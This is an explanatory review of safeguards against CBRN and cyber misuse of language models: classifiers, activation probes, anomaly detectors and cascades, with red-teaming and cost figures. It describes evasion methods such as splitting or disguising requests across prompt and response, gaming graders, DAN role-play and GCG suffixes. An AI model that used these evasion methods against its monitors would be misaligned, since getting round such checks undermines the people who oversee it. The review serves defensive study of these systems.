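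To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten CBRN questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on a checklist of details as answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be about as detailed as those from the unguarded model, the best participant obtained six, even with several reports combined.

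Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that happened to include items on the grading checklist. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

The prototype would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of harmless categories, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. In an automated test on attacks held out from training, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations,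 and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

The strongest results therefore come from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused almost half of its traffic. The improved version refused few harmless requests, but the people who attacked the prototype never attacked it, and people can invent attacks that an automated test doesn't include. Anthropic also mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty, while Sharma and colleagues report none. Anthropic may be counting a later public challenge.

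Sharma and colleagues also tested whether they needed to train classifiers. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the classification, with either 32 examples or instructions to reason first. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. This result favours training for a provider with one important, fairly stable policy. It is weaker evidence against models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI trained that model specifically to apply written policies, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a general assistant.

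### Judging the prompt and response together

When separate classifiers check the prompt and the response, an attacker can split or disguise harmful content so that neither looks harmful on its own. For example, a response that says to add the second ingredient slowly could be part of a cake recipe or of instructions for something dangerous, and an output classifier can't distinguish the two without the prompt.

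*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks of this kind, found in further testing of Anthropic's earlier design. The disguises usually made the served model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers but receive wrong instructions. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that some disguises do much less damage than others, and attackers may find ones that do even less.

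The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the served model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. It caches its work on the prompt to keep the amount of computation manageable.

A filter that reads both the prompt and the response can often recognise a request that was scattered across the prompt, because the model starts to put it back together in the response. The filter can also interpret a disguised answer more easily when it sees the instructions that set up the disguise. Reading the whole exchange required no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on the prompt and response together.

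Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs in red-teaming with eight CBRN questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Served model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
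| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative cost of the classifiers | 100% | 150% |

The separate classifiers had about 2.1 times as many vulnerabilities per query as the exchange classifier. The one attack that worked against the exchange classifier on all eight questions took a reported 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the separate classifiers. The exchange classifier's lower refusal rate suggests that it did not improve by blocking more exchanges overall, although the two systems handled different traffic.

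With so few vulnerabilities, the size of the improvement is uncertain. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce

226,000 × 13 / 695,000 ≈ 4.2 vulnerabilities

If vulnerabilities turned up independently, chance alone would reduce that count to two or fewer about a fifth of the time. They are not independent, since one skilled participant can find several related attacks, so the count is even less reliable.

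The two systems also protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifier largely determines the whole system's robustness. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to check responses, while the older output classifier was smaller. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers resist attacks better, so some of the gain may come from size. The argument for reading both the prompt and the response is still convincing, because an output classifier of any size cannot use information that appears only in the prompt.

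The larger model also accounts for the extra compute. The 50% increase is relative to the older pair of classifiers, not to the compute used to run Claude, but it applies to every conversation, including the harmless ones that make up almost all traffic. Anthropic later reduced the compute by screening traffic with a probe on the served model's activations and sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

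## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

A guard model has to process the whole conversation again, whereas a probe reuses the activations that the served model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = Wᵀψ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, W is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 3 gives 95% and −3 gives 5%. The activations can come from one layer or from several, joined into one list.

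Cunningham and colleagues, who built Anthropic's exchange classifier, illustrate the cost with Google's open Gemma 3 models. They give the 27-billion-parameter version 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The probe's computation is negligible compared with that of the served model.

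The computation adds up if a provider wants a separate probe for each of many kinds of misuse. A thousand probes of this size would need about 377 million operations per token. That is only about 5% of what the small classifier needs, but the service also has to store the probes' weights and run them without slowing its answers. *GateWatch* (2026) raises this problem and adds that ordinary probes' decisions are hard to interpret because each one combines thousands of activations. It proposes probes made of a few logic gates and runs 1,000 of them at once as a stress test. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a provider has to train new probes when it replaces the model.

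### Deciding before the answer is complete

A probe that monitors a streamed answer has to score every token, but its training labels usually describe whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about how pesticides work. One stays harmless and is labelled 0, while the other turns into a request for a nerve agent and is labelled 1. Ordinary training would push the probe's output towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in that opening is harmful.

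Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. The first is to average the scores over the last M tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) × (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

A single odd token then has little effect, while a harmful passage, which should score high for many tokens in a row, still stands out. In use, the probe replaces this with an exponential moving average,

eₜ = α × zₜ + (1 − α) × eₜ₋₁

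where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The service only has to remember one number between tokens instead of the last M scores.

The second change gives the tokens different weights in the training loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, p̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

As in Anthropic's earlier output classifier, y is the label and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. The estimate p̄ₜ is the probability that corresponds to z̄ₜ. The softmax weighting puts most of the weight on the tokens with the highest scores. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on those tokens.

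Take an exchange with only three scored positions, at −3, −3 and 4. The softmax gives the last position 99.8% of the weight.

| Correct label | Loss if all positions count equally | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

The probe receives almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for a single high score in a harmless exchange. This matches how the service works, because one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

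The team trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used in training. With the threshold set so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The probe did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as one about three times as large, built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

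Each change improved the probe on its own, and using both improved it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows smoothed away some of the signal. Using both changes also beat training on the running maximum, the method Anthropic had used for its first output classifier. Probes on fewer layers always did worse than the probe on all of them.

These results come from a fixed set of old attacks, cut to at most 20,000 tokens, and none were designed to evade this probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did, which matters for a provider whose customers include chemists. But the probe and the classifiers made different mistakes, so combining a probe with an external classifier works better than using either alone.

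The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point during the answer, so a flag in the last sentence would count as a success even though the user would already have most of the harmful text. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines the timing of alarms for a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself endlessly. Every detector scored nearly perfectly on standard measures for whole responses, including a rule that used only the response's length. But when the researchers compared each alarm with the point where the repetition began, probes with equal scores gave very different amounts of warning. On Apertus and Llama models, the probes fired before most of the loops they caught, while on Mistral the median alarm came after the loop had started. The same pattern may not hold for harmful answers, which could build up more gradually, but a provider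 that streams its answers should measure when its probe fires as well as whether it fires.

### Short attacks in long prompts

Averaging over a whole prompt hides a short attack in a long one, just as whole-prompt perplexity can miss a short suffix. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token prompt score +10 and the rest score −1. The mean is

(20 × 10 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.98

so the prompt looks almost exactly like a harmless one, which would average −1. The highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is +10.

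Taking only the highest-scoring token would also find the attack, but false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a million-token prompt 63% of the time. Averaging scores over a short window is a compromise that reduces these false alarms. In a ten-token window, one token at +10 and nine at −1 average only 0.1, while a harmful passage that fills the window keeps its full score.

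### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several ways of combining token scores in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes check whether prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because attackers' requests closely resemble those of people who defend networks. Each probe uses the activations xⱼ from a single layer about halfway through the model. In all the designs below except the first, a small neural network turns xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ before scoring.

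| Design | Score for a prompt of n tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) × Σⱼ w·xⱼ |
| Attention | Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ × (vₕ·yⱼ), where aₕⱼ = exp(qₕ·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(qₕ·yᵢ) |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ) |
| Rolling window (one head) | the highest value, over all windows of 10 tokens, of Σⱼ aⱼ × (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ |

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Each head h is a separate scorer with its own learned vectors. In the attention probe, vₕ determines a token's score and qₕ determines how much weight that score gets, so the probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight. MultiMax drops the weights and keeps only each head's highest score. The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average of the scores in each window and keeps the highest average.

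Attention weights reduce dilution but do not prevent it. Suppose qₕ·yⱼ is 5 for each of 20 harmful tokens and 0 for every other token. The harmful tokens get about 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.3% in a prompt of a million. Training on short prompts does not push an attention probe toward the much larger values of qₕ·yⱼ that it would need in a long one.

The probe can also compute attention efficiently during streaming, without revisiting earlier tokens. It keeps a running total of the weighted scores and another of the weights, adds each new token's contribution to both, and divides the first total by the second.

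The team trained most of the probes on 3,175 short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. The long test prompts were mostly computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks had a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. For the automated red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, and another automated check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. The table compares the probes with Gemini models given written instructions to classify the same prompts.

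| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Automated red-teaming missed | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe, scored with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 22.97% | 2.50% |
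| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Mean probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the mean probe missed almost every long attack. The attention probe missed most of them and flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although they describe it as flagging too much in long contexts. The MultiMax probe found nearly all the long attacks but raised many more false alarms. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, which would make it useless for programmers who paste in their code.

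The selected rolling-window probe largely solved the problem of long prompts without training on any. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because long prompts produce so many activations that the training data no longer fits in the chips' memory. In a model with 4,096 activations per token in each layer, stored at 2 bytes each, a single million-token prompt produces about 8 GB per layer.

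The changes that helped the probe handle long prompts did little to help it catch disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the automated red-teaming attacks, about twice as many as Flash. It also missed 26.25% of the attacks that built up over several messages, although the training data contained only 41 conversations of that kind. No design was best on every test. A simpler linear probe, scored by its highest exponential moving average, missed 5.41% of the multi-message attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

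The last column of the table combines nine error rates. Its values fit the formula

E = (50F + 5M + 2S) / 57

where F is the average false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M is the average share of attacks missed and S is the average false positive rate on harmless questions about security. For Flash, F is 0.5%, M is 11.5% and S is 16.9%, which gives 2.04%. The weights reflect a service where real attacks are rare and a false alarm on ordinary traffic is much worse than one on a question about hacking.

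Flash and Pro both have lower overall error than any probe in Kramár and colleagues' results table, although the paper says that the rolling-window probe scored with MultiMax outperforms all the language models. All but the weaker probe designs beat the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The differences among the best detectors are small compared with the uncertainty, and their ranking depends on how the errors are weighted. When missed attacks counted for 1 instead of 5, and the team reset the thresholds to match, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. At that setting, however, the probe missed 69.61% of the automated red-teaming attacks. Overall, a probe came close to a capable language model on this mix of tests at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

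The probe's design affected its error far more than the random starting point of its training did. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the trained probe that did best on validation data, which lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching from the mean probe to the best design lowered the typical error by about 3.9 points. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs. It independently found a design similar to MultiMax, and its final design had an overall error of 2.53%, about the same as the rolling-window probes.

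Google has put probes based on this work into production for Gemini. The study covers only prompts, so it does not show how well these designs would stop an answer partway through. It also used only one layer, and Anthropic's results suggest that adding more would help.

Changing the text that produces the activations can also make a probe less dependent on its training data. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), Tillman and Mossing showed in 2025 that adding a description of the detection task to the input improved monitoring on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* places this instruction after the user's message, on a temporary branch of the key-value cache. The probe uses the activations from that branch, and the service then returns to the original cache, so the instruction doesn't affect the answer. Only the instruction's tokens require extra computation. LeakGauge,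 which detects system-prompt extraction, uses a similar method with token probabilities. PIShield uses probes to detect prompt injection.

### Detectors based on gradients

In 2024, researchers tried another internal signal, the gradient, which measures how much a result would change if each of the numbers that produced it changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, but a service that only answers requests doesn't need to compute them.

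*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a reply that agrees to help, then computes the gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Jailbreak prompts produced similar gradient patterns in certain weights, which the paper calls safety-critical, while safe prompts produced different patterns. The detector needs no additional training, and with Llama 2 it outperformed Llama Guard on two public test sets, ToxicChat and XSTest.

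*Gradient Cuff* (2024) uses refusal loss, which reflects how likely the model is to refuse the prompt. The detector first checks the value of this loss, then the size of its gradient, which shows how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. The second check can catch a jailbreak that has lowered the chance of a refusal only slightly. The researchers report better detection than existing defences against six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Base64, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B.

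Both comparisons used the models and guards of their time, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Computing gradients also requires extra work for every prompt, whereas the main advantage of a probe is that it reuses activations the service already has. The detectors that Google and Anthropic have since built for their own services use activations.

### Unusual changes between layers

A probe needs examples of attacks to learn from. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200 harmless examples and flag prompts that the model processes in an unusual way. Their detector takes the activations h at the prompt's last token and measures how they change from each layer ℓ to the next:

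δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

It then compares the change with what is normal for that layer:

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of δ_ℓ over the harmless examples, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Dividing by σ_ℓ gives more weight to deviations in entries that normally vary little. For example, a deviation of 0.5 is five standard deviations in an entry whose standard deviation is 0.1, but only a quarter of a standard deviation in an entry whose standard deviation is 2.

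After putting the scores of all layers on a common scale in a vector z, the detector combines them:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

where z̄ is the average vector for harmless prompts. The matrix P accounts for layers that usually vary together, so the same deviation in two closely linked layers doesn't count twice. The detector blocks the prompt if D exceeds a threshold that about 10% of the harmless examples would exceed. All this happens during prefill and slows the service by less than 0.1%.

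Min and colleagues tested it on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DAN is a well-known role-play prompt that tells the model it has no rules.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts caught | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes caught | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play caught | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests caught | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
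| Harmless prompts flagged | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The false-alarm rates in the last row are too high for the detector to block prompts automatically on a public service. Out of a million harmless prompts, it would stop between 130,000 and 220,000, compared with 1,000 at the 0.1% false-alarm rate Anthropic used for its probe. The model with the highest detection rates also has the most false alarms.

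It is unclear how much the detector responds to attacks specifically and how much to any unusual input. The jailbreak tests compared attacks with ordinary instructions, not with harmless role-play, which might look just as unusual. Min and colleagues found that 200 general instructions did not work as harmless examples for an email or programming assistant, so an operator would have to collect new examples for each product. With suitable examples, the detector caught every text injection in emails and programming questions, with false positive rates of 13–19%. When the injection was code hidden among other code, it caught between 43% and 100%, depending on the model.

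A comparison with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, suggests that the layer-change detector performs worse because it doesn't use them. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is guessing. For plain harmful requests to Llama 3, LLMScan scored 0.986 and the layer-change detector 0.647, so the model's internal state contained clear evidence of harm that a measure of unusualness mostly missed. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the average gap over all attack types was only 0.03. To achieve its scores, LLMScan had to run the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took about 5 to 25 seconds. A linear probe also learns from labelled attacks but takes almost no time, so it would have been a more useful comparison for a provider.

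### Training a probe from a few attacks

A provider that has just discovered a new kind of attack may have only a handful of examples, but it has plenty of harmless traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the harmless examples can make up for the shortage. They trained probes to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers, using 1 to 10 positive examples for each probe. They trained one set of probes with an equal number of negative examples, and the other with 1,750 negative examples for spam or 340 for dishonesty.

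The extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of positives caught rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. A plausible reason is that one spam email and one normal email differ in many ways, such as length and subject, and a probe could learn any of them. With 1,750 normal emails of every length and on many subjects, most of those accidental differences no longer separate spam from normal email. Once there were 50 or more positives, the extra negatives barely improved AUC.

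They also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way raised the share of spam caught by 10.4 percentage points at the same false positive rate, about as much as doubling the real examples did. Using ten or twenty times as many examples made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated emails, some of which were nearly identical.

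The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers removed emails that the model misjudged. They did not test jailbreaks, whose authors change their wording to avoid detection. When applied to text messages instead of emails, the spam probes trained with extra negatives caught slightly less spam at the 1% rate than those trained on balanced data. A provider could reasonably use this method to build a first probe within hours of finding an attack, but would need more varied examples before relying on that probe to catch the next version of the attack.

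## Combining detectors under limits on cost and false alarms

A provider with one detector has to trade missed attacks against false alarms, and a better detector usually takes more compute. A cascade eases this tradeoff by screening all traffic with a detector that takes little compute and passing suspicious cases to one that takes more. The main difficulty, which a cascade can't remove, is that attacks are rare.

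### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 |

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of exchanges that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches and f is the false positive rate. Here it is 95 out of about 5,095, or 1.9%. Catching every attack would raise it only to 2.0%, because almost all the flags come from harmless exchanges. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Even confirming such a rate is hard. A tester would need about 315,000 harmless exchanges without a single false alarm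 to be 95% confident of it.

Low precision matters least when the detector is used to block exchanges. It stops 95 of the 100 attacks and interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000, and most of the users interrupted can reword the question or drop it without much loss. The interruptions are somewhat unfairly distributed, since a toxicologist will be blocked far more often than someone planning a holiday.

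Human review is more expensive. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 425 hours on these flags and read about 54 for each attack they found.

Banning an account after one flag would be indefensible, because about 98% of flags would be wrong. Repeated flags are better evidence, but false alarms cluster in certain accounts. If the harmless exchanges came from 100,000 accounts with 100 exchanges each, and false alarms fell at random, about 4,900 accounts would get at least one false flag, 120 would get at least two, and only two would get three or more. But the toxicologist's tenth question resembles her first nine, so a rule that bans accounts after three flags would repeatedly ban people in her profession. Before banning an account, a provider therefore needs either a person to read the exchanges or other evidence about the account.

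### The cascade rule and its cost

Kramár and colleagues, who built the Gemini probes, write the rule for a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the cheap detector gives an exchange the score s, then

- s ≤ τ₁: treat the exchange as harmless
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: let the costlier detector decide
- s ≥ τ₂: treat the exchange as harmful

The upper threshold saves some compute, but it leaves the lightweight detector's most confident false alarms uncorrected. Anthropic's cascades have only the lower threshold, so every suspicious exchange gets a second check.

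A false alarm from the first detector uses some compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the provider can set τ₁ low. A miss is worse because no later check corrects it. If the first detector escalates 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. Adding the first detector slightly lowers the detection rate but saves a lot of compute.

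The average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two detectors and e is the share of exchanges escalated. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade for Claude Opus 4 from two exchange classifiers, which judge a response together with its prompt. The costlier one was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the cheaper one was about a third of its size and cost. They set the cheaper classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. If the costlier classifier costs 1 per exchange,

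C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the more expensive classifier on everything, and the cheaper classifier accounts for 77% of that cost (0.33 / 0.43).

Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system cost 5.4 times less than their earlier exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the newer Haiku-based classifier, which cost a third as much as its predecessor even without the cascade. Multiplying that threefold saving by the cascade's saving gives about 7 rather than the reported 5.4, possibly because the inputs are rounded.

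Halving the share escalated would lower the cost from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving c₁, the cost of the cheap classifier, would lower it to 0.27. Replacing that classifier with a probe would almost eliminate c₁.

### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's later system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe on all exchanges as the model generates its answers. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

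z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores real traffic alongside the existing one. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. If the probe itself uses almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 on the scale above. This is 7.9 times less than the earlier cascade's 0.43, which agrees with the reported saving of roughly eight times. The system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

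The system flagged 0.05% of all queries, so it would refuse fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, although Cunningham and colleagues count every query. If attacks are rare, the difference is small and most of the refusals are false alarms, as in the illustrative service.

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for its original classifiers. That comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, and it came from a different sample of conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

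Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In these two invented cases, the service refuses any exchange with a combined score above 0.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemist's harmless question | 3 | −5 | −0.60 |
| A disguised attack | 4 | −1 | 1.75 |

The probe alone would refuse both, and the classifier alone would allow both. The combined score gets both right.

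More generally, if two scores have equally large random errors with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the error in their average has variance

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two detectors' scores reduces the typical error by only about 3% when their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but by 19% when the correlation is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two external classifiers did. Accordingly, adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced attack success much more than adding a second external classifier did.

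Cunningham and colleagues trained all of these detectors on similar data, so the likely explanation is what each one takes as input. Both external classifiers process the text from scratch, while the probe uses the served model's internal computation, including any information the model has extracted from a disguised request in order to answer it. This explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. The researchers also chose each pair's weights using the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably made little difference for that pair.

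On this fixed set of old attacks, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier was more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The classifier accounts for nearly all of the cascade's compute, which implies that only about 1% of exchanges reached it. The production system escalates several times that share.

### Testing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four systems to compare them. They again counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions.

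| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-classifier cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Relative compute | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
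| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported. The claim that the production system is the most robust of the four has much weaker support, because it depends on a single vulnerability. Suppose the production system and the exchange classifier were equally robust. Red-teamers found three vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and the production system received 47% of the queries. The chance that it would account for at most one of the three is

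0.533³ + 3 × 0.467 × 0.533² ≈ 55%

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is therefore statistically indistinguishable from two in 226,000. Even against the separate classifiers, an equally robust production system would have a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable, by the same calculation.

The evidence is stronger that the newer designs as a group improved on the separate classifiers. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems about 4.5% of the time. This estimate again assumes that vulnerabilities are independent, so the true figure is probably higher.

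The red-teaming rules also changed between the tests of the exchange classifier and the cascade. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and gave participants test questions with the checklists used to grade answers. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. But participants also no longer had to use limited credits for queries, so they may have sent more careless ones, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries without making the system safer.

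Discovery times give a different ranking. The production system's one vulnerability reportedly took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues present as the longest minimum time for any system. Because only one vulnerability was found, 30 hours is also the production system's average, which is shorter than the averages for the cascade (33 hours) and the exchange classifier (more than 33 hours).

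No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the system to answer all eight questions, for either the cascade or the production system. However, according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than the small differences in the table, because the bounty results reflect only what one group found under one set of rules. Although the footnote concerns only the earlier cascade, it is a good reason not to take the bounty results as proof that the production system has no universal jailbreak.

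A cascade also adds connections between components, and these can fail. Cunningham and colleagues report that software faults created effective jailbreaks during development, so a provider has to test the whole system as well as each classifier.

### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues used the two-threshold rule to combine their selected probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models they had compared with the probe.

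To choose the thresholds, they first sort prompts by the probe's score and imagine sending all of them to Flash. They then hand prompts back to the probe from both ends of the list. For the k lowest-scoring prompts, the added error is

L(k) = Σᵢ (error if the probe passes prompt i − error if Flash decides)

and a similar sum, R(k), covers prompts at the top of the list, which the probe would flag. At each step, the method hands back prompts from whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. This is how a cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts. It also means that sending more prompts to Flash eventually makes the cascade worse.

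A provider with a fixed budget might want to switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds, one costing slightly more than the budget and the other slightly less. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by repeating a request until the random choice is favourable. The setting with the lowest error doesn't require random switching.

They minimise the weighted error from their probe tests, which gives the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed attack rate. In the illustrative service, one percentage point of missed attacks is a single attack, while one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 exchanges. The weighting therefore counts one missed attack as much as 10,000 false alarms. The right ratio depends on the harm an attack could do. This one may give too little weight to missing a request that would help someone disable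 a hospital's network, and too much to missing a crude phishing email.

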